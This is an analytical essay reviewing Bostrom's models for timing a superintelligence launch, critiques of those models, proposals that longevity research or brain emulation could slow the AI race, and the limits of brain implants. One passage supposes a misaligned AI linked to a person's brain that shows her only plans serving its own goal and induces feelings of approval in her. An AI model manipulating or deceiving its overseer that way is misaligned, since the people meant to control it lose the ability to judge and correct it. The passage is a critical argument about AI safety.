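Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He raises a person's total of discounted years to the power of 0.74, so doubling that total makes a life only about 1.7 times as valuable. The exponent comes from health economics research on lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for people choosing between lives that last centuries.

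The changes accumulate in this table, again for a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| And life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| And caution about gambling with one's life | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

These refinements move the launch date by a few years and leave the launch risk between 15% and 25%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial aversion to risk does not radically alter the picture. That is true of this example, but in others the best launch date changes far more. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately in the basic model, but to wait 29 years when only discounting is added.

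### Economic growth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones had weighed AI risk against economic growth. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs. A risk of 1% a year, for example, would add up to about a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years.

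The planner's answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value quickly, the planner should stop early, because more income adds little to the lives of people who are already comfortable, while extinction still takes all their remaining years. When Jones also lets the AI reduce death rates, the planner will tolerate a much greater total risk, because the AI can now extend the lives it endangers. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods and faster software therefore has much less reason to accept the risk than someone who expects a cure for ageing.

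### A pause at the last moment

So far safety research has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once engineers had built a system capable of superintelligence but not yet released it, because researchers could study the system itself and use it to help them. His more elaborate model assumes that research then reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year indefinitely.

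Bostrom sums up his result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should hurry to build the machine and then pause before deploying it. Suppose the machine would ordinarily arrive in five years, the risk today is 50%, and safety research removes 5% a year until then. If nobody can change the arrival date, Bostrom's table gives a pause of 1.3 years. If people can also speed up the work, they should build the machine at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

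The lengths of these pauses come largely from the model's assumptions. The table for a fixed arrival date contains 44 pauses, and 32 of them last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the times when the assumed bursts of progress end. The model supports the general idea that a pause is worth most when researchers are learning fastest, but it provides no independent evidence that the right length is about a year.

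The risk can also remain high after a short pause. If the AI existed today and had a 50% chance of killing everyone, 1.3 years of pause at the assumed rates of safety progress would reduce that chance to about 26%. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this is the best time to launch because safety progress then slows to 5% a year.

In another version, the machine's risk of causing a catastrophe is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Engineers test the machine each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a machine with a 30% risk fails 30% of its tests. If they act on the results, they launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom notes that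 the benefit depends on whether the people in charge would let a bad result delay a launch.

### Who gains from an early launch

These models use an average person, but the old and the young have conflicting interests. Someone with about eight years to live should accept an immediate launch with a 50% risk that it will kill them, even if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, because they would probably die waiting. A healthy 22-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. Waiting ten years barely reduces her chance of living until the launch, and it removes nearly two-thirds of the risk that the launch will kill her. On purely selfish grounds, she should want a delay of decades.

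Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way, and argues that fairness favours an earlier launch. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, more to gain from a successful one and less time to wait. Bostrom points out that the younger populations of poor countries do not make up for their shorter life expectancy.

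Age complicates the argument, because one could argue that an 80-year-old has already had a full share of life and a child has not. Bostrom replies with the case of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without a drug, of which there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. Another view holds that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. That would justify a much later launch, since the young could lose a normal lifespan and the old have little left to gain.

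Bostrom thinks people find the full-cup view attractive because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, which a cure for ageing would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that many very old people still want to live, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren.

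The argument from fairness also assumes that everyone would get the treatment, which one reader questioned. If only one survivor in ten received it, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even probability for the average person would fall from 97% to 77%. For the other nine, any risk would be a loss. Poor people would then face the same chance of extinction as everyone else for a much smaller share of the benefit, and prioritarians would have reason to oppose an early launch.

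### Is 97% an acceptable risk?

The fiercest criticism of the launch-or-never model began with a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe could be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader took this literally and proposed a bargain in which a superintelligence kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet nearly anybody would find the bargain monstrous. It is arguably better than the gamble, since it leaves survivors who could have descendants.

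Bostrom answered that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores fairness and people's caution about large gambles, so he went on to build other models. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would leave a terrible inequality between winners and losers.

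Bostrom is right about the purpose of the first model. But the reader replied that the same comparison counts against the later models, where the risks are lower but still enormous. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best policy in the basic timing model is to launch when the risk has fallen to 32%. Bostrom also encourages the reading he rejects by writing in his abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

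Häggström thinks the paper's disclaimers serve as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present a case for hurrying and, if anyone objects, say that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström insists that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one that considers future generations until later. Bostrom states in the paper that it implies no particular policy on its own, but he then offers its slogan as a possible practical upshot, and readers will remember the slogan. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed its summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

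### Fates worse than death

In Bostrom's models, a launch either succeeds or kills everyone. Several readers pointed out that the outcome could be worse than everyone dying if the people who control a superintelligence made it obey them alone and ruled everyone else permanently, with no possibility of revolt or escape. One reader considered this a typical result of nearly solving alignment.

The break-even probability of failure falls sharply if failure can be worse than death. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the successful ones would be good, the probability would drop from 97% to just under 49%. If those years were ten times as bad, it would be about 9%.

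Another reader replied that rulers whose machines did every job better than people would have no economic use for servants. The first reader answered that powerful people often enjoy dominating others whether or not they profit from it. The history of slavery and tyranny gives some support to both views, but it can't settle how anyone would behave with powers that no ruler has had.

In his conclusion, Bostrom uses uncertainty about failure when it favours launching. He says that the tolerable probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, because such a machine might not kill everyone. Anyone who counts the chance of surviving a misaligned machine should also count the chance that survival would be worse than death, although Bostrom can fairly say that nobody knows how to put a number on such outcomes.

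### Consent

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to an operation. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions asking the patient, though a heart patient signs a consent form before surgery. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes what he calls the most momentous action in human history. He doesn't demand that every person on Earth agree, which he admits would amount to a ban.

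Häggström says that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would not accept even 1% and would think the question absurd. An advocate of early launch could argue that such people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and although he doesn't oppose every kind, he does not favour one that risks killing everyone.

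A defender of Bostrom could argue that delay also lacks consent, since a dying woman whom an earlier launch would have saved never agreed to wait. But ordinary morality suggests that delay doesn't require consent. A doctor needs permission to try a dangerous treatment on somebody, but a laboratory that takes an extra year to develop a drug doesn't need permission from everyone who might have used it. The comparison with surgery also works against Bostrom, because no surgeon may operate on eight billion people on the ground that it would raise their average life expectancy.

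Asking for consent would probably delay the launch. About half the world's people are in their early thirties or younger, and by Bostrom's reasoning most of them would gain from waiting. A majority vote would also bind the oldest voters to a decision that might lead to their deaths. Häggström does not discuss this problem with his proposal.

### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that his models assume someone can choose when AI is launched. He lists more than a dozen ways that real attempts to slow AI could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, require a surveillance system that outlasts its purpose, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

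One reader thought most of this list attacked straw men, and said a pause in 2023 might have been too early but one in 2026 was unlikely to be. Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to the items. He also says much less about what might go wrong if companies raced to build the machine, although he urges them to hurry in his slogan. His list is most useful as a guide to designing a pause.

The pause Bostrom likes best is one that the leading company takes alone, using up its lead over its rivals. It needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But Bostrom says the lead is only a few months, and many of the pauses in his table last 1.3 years or longer. A pause that long would require rivals to agree or governments to step in, which would bring back most of the dangers he lists.

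An agreement to pause AI development may weaken over time even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer that would need 12 months to catch up with the leader when a pause begins. After 24 months of full compliance, it would need only 5.74 months. For a proposed 36-month pause, the last review date the agreement can support is about 19 months in, or about 25 if the parties also do matched safety research. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about computing power and costs, but they suggest that a long pause would have to limit computing power as well as the training of new systems.

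In Bostrom's basic model, delay is dangerous because people die of old age and disease in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a different danger, which is that a delay can contribute to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A laboratory that spends an extra month on safety research lowers the risk of everything it develops afterwards, but during that month it remains exposed to the systems it already has. The month reduces the chance of catastrophe only if the first effect is larger.

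### Medicine without superintelligence

If doctors could keep people alive longer, fewer would die waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Most people now alive could still expect to be alive then, because their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as their current risk over less than ten years.

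He also tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as the machine exists. With a starting risk of 50% and the machine available now, the best pause in one scenario grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to nearly 15 if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

Bostrom models eight schedules of safety progress and several degrees of impatience but never estimates how likely medicine is to make large gains without superintelligence, which some readers found the paper's strangest omission. A 35-year-old with a fair chance of reaching longevity escape velocity through ordinary research should be much less willing to gamble on superintelligence than someone with no such chance. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought progress had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence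 might speed it up.

Others asked why Bostrom had left out cryonics. If people who died during the wait were preserved, a later superintelligence might be able to revive them. If half of those who died could be revived, the best wait in the worked example would rise from 9.4 years to about 17. Bostrom said there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, and that they may have done so for decades, but hardly anyone has signed up.

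## Whether longevity research would slow the AI race

Several writers argue that research on ageing is a kind of AI safety work. They reason that some of the people building AI hurry because they expect to die and see superintelligence as their best chance of escaping death. If medicine could treat ageing effectively without superintelligence, these people could afford to wait. They would also have more to lose, since a catastrophe would deprive them of centuries of life instead of decades.

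Bostrom's models imply that people should wait longer for advanced AI if medicine improves. The case for longevity research also includes the prediction that AI developers would actually wait longer.

### An experiment on middle-aged mice

*Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that donors to the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation's experiments on mice would also be reducing the risk from AI. David Wood is the foundation's part-time executive director. He often hears people say that superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas ageing certainly will. Wood thinks they leave out a third possibility, treating ageing with existing biotechnology and AI. They dismiss it because decades of research have achieved so little. They point out that the best way to lengthen the life of an ordinary middle-aged mouse is still to feed it less, which scientists have known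 since the 1930s.

Wood's foundation wants to prove these pessimists wrong. It gives 18-month-old mice, which would normally live to about 30 months, several treatments at once, each meant to repair a different kind of damage. The aim is to at least double the time they have left, which would be like a 50-year-old with a life expectancy of 80 living to 110. The first trial, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Their benefits were additive but did not double the mice's remaining lifespan. A second trial, of eight treatments, is in its pilot phase, and Wood thinks a third is more likely to succeed, by the end of 2030.

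Wood is raising money for his own organisation, but his claims are modest. He calls the link between ageing and AI risk a hypothesis, accepts that profit, geopolitics and prestige also make developers reckless, and doesn't want anyone to cut back on alignment research.

Others have made bolder versions of the argument. One advocate told effective altruists that longevity medicine might placate AI builders who could not be persuaded to care about future generations, and gave this as one reason for entering the field. Another proposed completely reversing human ageing before anyone builds human-level AI, assuming that ageing is the easier problem. Ageing may be easier, if only because doctors can learn from failed treatments, while a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Even so, reversing ageing could take longer than building human-level AI.

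The first advocate also saw how the plan might backfire. Longer lives would at first mostly extend the careers of people who make AI more powerful, because few safety researchers are near retirement. Success against ageing might also encourage people who don't consider AI dangerous to build it faster, to help finish solving ageing.

### Why the builders hurry

None of these writers cites a survey of AI researchers' motives. When a reader objected that there was no evidence that fear of death drives the race, the writer who proposed reversing ageing first agreed, saying that people don't admit to wanting to live forever. The writer's example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who talks publicly about adding ten years of healthy life but has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. This suggests that Altman would like to survive, but it doesn't show that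 he builds AI for that reason. And if builders' silence about death counts as evidence that they fear it, hardly anything could count against the theory.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has talked about his father's death in 2006 from an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Within four years, a new treatment had raised the cure rate to about 95%. Amodei said this taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems", according to Fortune (2025), and he regards AI as the only way to tackle biological problems that are "beyond human scale". Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* adds that the death led him to switch from theoretical physics to biology.

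Death motivates at least one important AI builder, Amodei, but he describes grief and concern for other patients. Extending his own life would not remove that motive. Curing patients' diseases would remove much of it, but Amodei thinks scientists need AI to find the cures, so he is unlikely to wait to see whether they can do it without AI.

Other motives for racing to build AI would remain after any medical breakthrough. One is money. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that question in his private journal days after telling Elon Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The journal was a focus of the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. One line in a journal can't establish what drives a person, let alone an industry, but a longer life would hardly make a billion dollars less attractive. Rivalry matters too.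 When Anthropic briefly held back a model to check how dangerous it was, Amodei found the delay painful because of the competition. Curiosity is harder to document, but researchers who love the work would presumably love it just as much if they expected to live much longer.

Even a purely selfish AI developer has little reason to hurry unless he is old or ill. If the yearly risk of dying is 3% at 75 and rises by about a tenth with each year of age, as in de Grey's account of escape velocity, a 35-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. Accidents make the real figure somewhat higher. If ten years of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe by several percentage points, he should want to wait. Investors and politicians in their seventies have much more reason to hurry.

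The attitude Wood describes is easier to find among people waiting for a cure for ageing. One regular in longevity circles reports that people there are very excited about AI curing ageing and tend to dismiss worries about safety. Most of them don't build AI, but they vote, donate and argue in public. Progress against ageing might therefore weaken opposition to a pause, which seems a more plausible way to slow the AI race than changing engineers' minds.

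### How much a treatment would change the calculation

Suppose builders do weigh their chances as Bostrom's models assume. In a scenario Wood calls illustrative, treatments available by 2035 would make people with a biological age of 60 or more effectively at least five years younger, and treatments available by 2040 would make them ten years younger. If the risk of dying rises 10% with each year of age, being five years younger cuts it by 38% and being ten years younger by 61%.

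In the worked example from Bostrom's basic model, cutting everyone's death rate by 38% at the outset would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to about 13, and cutting it by 61% would lengthen it to about 18. These figures overstate the delay that Wood's treatments would justify, because the treatments would arrive years into the wait.

Giving people more years to lose would only slightly reduce the risk worth taking on AI. In Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and never launching it, if medicine doubled the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 94%, because a successful launch would still offer 1,400 years of life.

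In the extreme case, where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year once the machine exists, Bostrom finds that the best pause becomes longer, "but not dramatically so". One reason is that most of the safety gains in his model come in the first year or so of the pause. The other is that he discounts the future by 3% a year. In the model, the risk of dying and the discounting both count against waiting. Together they come to about 5.5% a year before the death rate falls (2.5% for death and 3% for discounting) and about 3.1% afterwards, so more than half the incentive to launch remains. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the total falls from 4% to about 1.6%, which helps explain why the best pause is then much longer.

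Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch superintelligence without an extremely long delay, provided that life after the launch would be much better and safety research kept making progress. Someone who wanted superintelligence for wealth, new abilities or an end to boring work would still want it after a cure for ageing.

One part of his analysis does favour Wood. Confidence that a treatment is coming is enough to lengthen the best wait, so a striking result in mice could have some effect years before any doctor treated a patient. But drugs that work in mice often don't work as well in people, and a builder who knew that would want more evidence before slowing down.

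### Ageing trials in 2026

Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, announced on 9 June 2026 that it had given the first patient a treatment meant to make old cells behave like young ones. According to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026), doctors inject three genes into one eye of a patient with glaucoma, who then takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch the genes on. In animals, the method restored some lost vision.

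The trial will have about 18 participants and will mainly test whether the treatment is safe. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that if the genes stay active too long, a cell may lose its specialised identity and could become cancerous. The company left out a fourth gene because it is associated with cancer, and chose the eye because any harm should stay there. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who co-founded the company, is more ambitious. Primera Hora's *Inician primeros ensayos clínicos para revertir la edad en humanos* (2026) reports a prediction that a pill to reverse ageing could be available by 2035 for about $100 a month. Such a pill would have to work safely throughout the body, while this early trial treats only one eye.

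Showing that an effective treatment extends life takes time. In the SELECT trial, the weight-loss drug semaglutide reduced deaths over about 3.3 years, according to FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*. But the participants were overweight and already had heart disease, so many were at risk of dying during the trial. If the risk of dying rises by 10% with each year of age, 50-year-olds die at less than a tenth of the rate of 75-year-olds. A trial in healthy middle-aged people would need far more participants or many more years.

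Mikhail Batin and Alexey Turchin run a life-extension foundation in Moscow. In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), they and their co-authors hoped that AI would find biomarkers of ageing, measurements that predict how long someone will live, so that researchers could tell whether a drug slowed ageing before the participants died.

A trial reported in September 2026 shows the promise of this method and its main difficulty. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that progressively scars the lungs (TechSpot, *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger*, 2026). Six "clocks" that estimate biological age from proteins gave younger readings in treated patients. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, cautions that researchers still have to distinguish slower ageing from successful treatment of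 the disease. A patient whose lungs improve may have healthier blood proteins for that reason alone. Testing the drug in people without the disease would help settle the question.

A superintelligence might face the same delays. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* argues that it couldn't quickly learn the long-term effects of its treatments on human bodies. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI just short of superintelligence, whose medicines would have to go through clinical trials, but in his models death rates fall as soon as a superintelligence is launched successfully. If a superintelligence also needed 15 years of trials, most 80-year-olds would die before the cure arrived. They have the strongest reason to want an early launch, and explaining this to them would cost less than research on rejuvenating mice.

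Longevity treatments will probably not arrive in time if superintelligence comes soon. The advocate who wanted to placate the AI builders conceded that longevity research would help little if general AI were less than ten years away. If superintelligence arrives in about seven years, as Häggström fears, no treatment would make the builders less hurried, and Wood would have to rely on results in mice to change their expectations.

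### Cryonics for those who would miss the cure

Cryonics needs no long trial before people can use it. For Batin and colleagues, plan A is to survive until the treatments exist, and cryonics is plan B, for people who die before then. They suggest that wearable devices could warn a cryonics organisation when a member is about to die, so that its staff arrive in time. Plan C is to save enough personal data, such as DNA, videos and social-media posts, for a future AI to reconstruct the person.

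Cryonics has an advantage over medicine as a way to slow AI, because a preserved person can wait 50 years for a safe superintelligence as easily as five, provided that somebody maintains the storage. Turchin and his co-authors think that only a superintelligence could recover the information in a frozen brain. If so, cryonics patients need a friendly superintelligence eventually but have little reason to care when it arrives, so they would have good reason to support a long pause and to oppose a permanent ban.

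However, few people believe preservation will work. Three companies had preserved about 250 people when Batin and colleagues wrote. Anyone who thinks revival is unlikely will still be afraid of dying first. A patient who expects to wait a century also has to trust that the organisation will stay in business, which some early ones did not. Altman's arrangement with Nectome has not noticeably slowed his work on AI.

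### Are life extension and safe AI the same project?

Batin and colleagues think life-extension advocates can fund both medicine and AI. In their view, today's narrow AI, which does one kind of task, can find treatments for ageing that will keep more people alive until superintelligence arrives. They also think superintelligence may be safer if it develops from medical research rather than weapons research.

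The claim about treatments has the most evidence. Several drugs lengthen the lives of mice, usually by 10% to 15%. The paper offers a guess that such drugs might add about 5% in people, or roughly four years to an 80-year life. Combinations could do more, and in a few mouse studies the effects multiplied, though some drugs interfere with each other. Even at a single dose of each drug, there are 1,024 combinations of ten drugs and more than a million of twenty, too many for anyone to test. The paper proposes using a neural network to pick out the promising ones, much as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, picked out promising moves. This is a reasonable use of AI, but the network would need data from experiments that mostly haven't happened yet.

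The claim that such treatments would keep more people alive until superintelligence arrives rests mainly on arithmetic. If everyone received four extra years of life early enough, the people saved would be those who would otherwise have died in the last four years before the cure. At de Grey's figure of 100,000 deaths a day, that is about 146 million people. The estimate is the same whether the cure comes in 2040 or 2090, but it holds only if superintelligence provides a cure and doesn't kill everyone.

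The authors also suggest that AI could improve faster than the risk of death rises, since they say AI doubles in performance every year, while the risk of death doubles about every seven years of a person's life. The comparison means little, because a program can become twice as good at recognising images without preventing any deaths. The authors themselves report that a computer program was already diagnosing patients better than doctors in 1979, and that no revolution in medicine followed. They also expect that AI could take decades longer to reach medical practice than to succeed in the laboratory.

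No experimental evidence supports the safety claim. Its main premise is that an AI keeps its makers' values, and people who build medical AI want to preserve lives. Batin and colleagues also expect brain implants to bring people and machines closer together. But a maker's good intentions do not automatically become the machine's goals, and a medical goal can itself be dangerous, as in the example of the order to minimise deaths. Batin and colleagues recognise this problem and make the claim depend on exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They also warn that medical AI might be under less control than military AI, and might lead to brain-like designs that some researchers consider especially dangerous.

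*Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* says in its printed version only that medical superintelligence "could be safer" than military AI, but the abstract on the journal's web page calls it "intrinsically safer". The paper's arguments support, at most, the more cautious printed wording.

### A pause that exempts medicine

If medical AI is both useful and fairly safe, governments could stop work on general AI and let the medical work continue. One writer who proposes this used to worry that belief in life extension would make AI researchers hurry. The writer now thinks exempting medical AI could make a pause much easier to accept, because supporters of the pause would no longer be asking dying people to give up hope of a cure. But the writer admits that nobody could guarantee that medical research would contribute nothing to superintelligence.

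How much longevity research contributed to the AI race would depend on the AI system it used. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, can't write a business plan or book a flight, and some opponents of general AI think medicine needs only tools like it. But Batin and colleagues also look forward to "artificial scientists" that read the literature, form hypotheses, organise experiments and publish the results. A machine that could do all that in biology could probably do much of it in AI research, so a pause that exempted such machines would forbid little.

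A narrower exemption would still have drawbacks. Batin and colleagues describe healthcare as the largest potential source of funding for AI, and some of that money would pay for chips and engineers that companies could later use for general systems. Companies would also have an incentive to label general systems as medical. Bostrom warns that specialised AI could help more people make biological weapons, and a system that understands human biology well enough to treat ageing might be among the most useful for that purpose. Regulators would have to judge each system by its abilities, not its label.

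How much patients would lose under a narrow exemption depends on what is holding medicine back. Wood thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that researchers had spent five decades collecting, and he expects a treatment for ageing to require a similar effort to collect data, which existing AI could then analyse. If so, governments could ban artificial scientists and delay the cure only slightly. Amodei thinks human researchers can't cope with biology's complexity, in which case the same ban would lead to many deaths.

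## Enhanced humans, brain interfaces and brain emulation as routes to safe AI

If biology is too complex for human researchers, as Amodei thinks, making a superintelligence safe may also be too hard for them. Some transhumanists propose to solve this by making people more intelligent, connecting human brains to AI, or copying human minds into computers. They already wanted these things for their own sake, so it is worth checking carefully whether any of them would make AI safer.

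### Joining a brain to the machine

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, argues that people have already half merged with their phones, but that typing with two thumbs is a very slow way to communicate with a computer. He hopes a fast enough brain link would make AI an extension of its user.

Batin, Turchin and their co-authors expect medical AI to lead to better implants. In their view, good implants would make superintelligence more likely to emerge from people and machines working together than from a machine alone. A human mind would then be part of the superintelligence and direct its goals from the inside.

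Brain interfaces are attractive because nobody would have to write down human values, which proved hard with the order to minimise deaths. A person connected to the machine could object as soon as it proposed something horrible, even if no engineer had thought to forbid it.

But a faster connection to a machine doesn't give its user control over it. Suppose the machine considers a million plans a second and the user can judge only one. Even if the connection can send her all million, she has to trust the machine to choose which plan she judges and to describe it fairly. If the machine has a goal of its own, it can show her plans that serve that goal and that she is likely to approve. If she can trust it, somebody has already aligned it, and she could have given it the same instructions through a keyboard.

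An implant that can write to the brain as well as read from it would also let a misaligned machine influence the person who was supposed to restrain it. Producing a feeling of approval in her might be easier than acting in ways that earned it. Competition would add to this risk, because a company whose human partners took time to think would lose to one whose partners let the machine decide.

Implants might still help in a smaller way, by giving engineers better evidence of what people want than typed answers do. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026), a physician who led a recent review of brain emulation, writes that implanted electrodes of the kind Neuralink uses usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time. A human brain has about 86 billion. Adding electrodes causes more damage, because each thread has to pierce brain tissue. Microscopes can follow up to a million neurons,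 but only after researchers have genetically altered the cells and dug down to them. A machine wouldn't need to record every neuron to learn that somebody disapproves of a plan, but making a person part of a superintelligence would require a much better connection than present devices provide.

### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would run the human mind on the computer itself, removing the slow biological brain that a brain interface relies on. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which draws on a workshop held in Oxford in 2007, sets out what this would require at each of the three steps Bostrom had outlined in his history of transhumanism: scan, interpret and simulate. For the scan, the workshop's participants broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. To interpret the images, software would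 have to correct distortions, find the synapses where neurons connect, and estimate from the scan how they behave. The simulation would need a virtual body and surroundings as well as a brain.

In principle, engineers could emulate a brain with little idea of how it produces thought. They would need a complete inventory of its parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours. The brain would also need to have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which a summary can replace the finer workings. Computers have such a level, which is why a laptop can run an old console game without modelling the electrons in the console's chips. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible.

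*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a program that merely behaves like someone, using the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the brain processes that generate her answers.

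This is also why an emulation might be safe. A program that has learned to imitate kindness may behave quite differently in a situation its training didn't cover. An emulation of a kind person would be kind for the same reasons she is. Instead of specifying human values, engineers would choose somebody decent and copy her, scruples included, and she could then work on alignment, perhaps in many copies. (Whether she would have survived the procedure is a separate question.)

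The weak point of brain emulation is the accuracy it requires. According to the summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence 27*, an emulation may need to be more accurate to copy somebody's values than to do a job. Employers might therefore accept emulations that nobody should trust with the future. Bostrom also doubted that human nature is a good template, since people are often not very nice, and noted that nobody could easily predict what an emulation would do once engineers began modifying it.

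A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, explains why an emulated person's values might change even if nobody deliberately modified them. A brain's wiring changes as it learns, and the rules for those changes depend on chemistry that nobody yet knows how to measure in a whole living brain. Antidepressants, hormones and lost sleep affect these processes. If engineers got the rules slightly wrong, the emulation might seem like the original for a few minutes and then drift, as a person does after months on a powerful drug. The result, according to the memo, could be someone "effectively drunk or insane". Engineers could keep the wiring fixed, but then the emulation couldn't form new memories and would be useless as a researcher.

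### When Bostrom would promote emulation

Even a good emulation might only postpone the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes the arrival of emulations from a possible second transition, when the emulations or their employers build AI that isn't based on any brain. Humanity would have to survive both. He thinks emulation probably reduces the danger of the first. The second might be milder too, because emulations would be fast, numerous and perhaps cleverer than people, so new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it.

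Some invented numbers show why he reaches no firm verdict. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 10% risk and the later move to AI carries 20%. The chance of getting through both steps is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. The longer route is riskier, although each step is safer than going straight to AI. If emulations could cut the second risk to 15%, the total would fall to 23.5% and the longer route would be safer.

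So Bostrom's support is conditional. On the reading group's summary, promoting emulation looks better to someone who:

- doubts that ordinary humans can solve the problem of controlling AI;
- is not very worried about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, or a world with several rival powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

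The timing condition matters because funding emulation can change which technology arrives first only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. That was at least arguable in 2014, but it is much harder to believe now.

### From a fly to a person

*See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced on 3 September 2026 that Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners had mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map took about ten years to make and contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes it as the largest complete brain map by neuron count. A human brain has some 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

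A brain map shows which cells connect, but not all their electrical properties or how chemical signals spread among them. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* warns readers not to mistake the map of a fly's brain for a digital copy of the fly. To find out how neurons behave, researchers have to record them in living animals, which has progressed less than mapping. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and a wiring diagram dating from 1986, moves too much for this. In the best recordings, Schons writes, researchers held the worm still and captured about half its neurons for a few minutes.

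The simulations have corresponding gaps. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used an earlier map of about 140,000 fly neurons to reproduce feeding and grooming. Signals from simulated taste cells spread through the network much as they do in real flies. But the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model didn't learn or fly.

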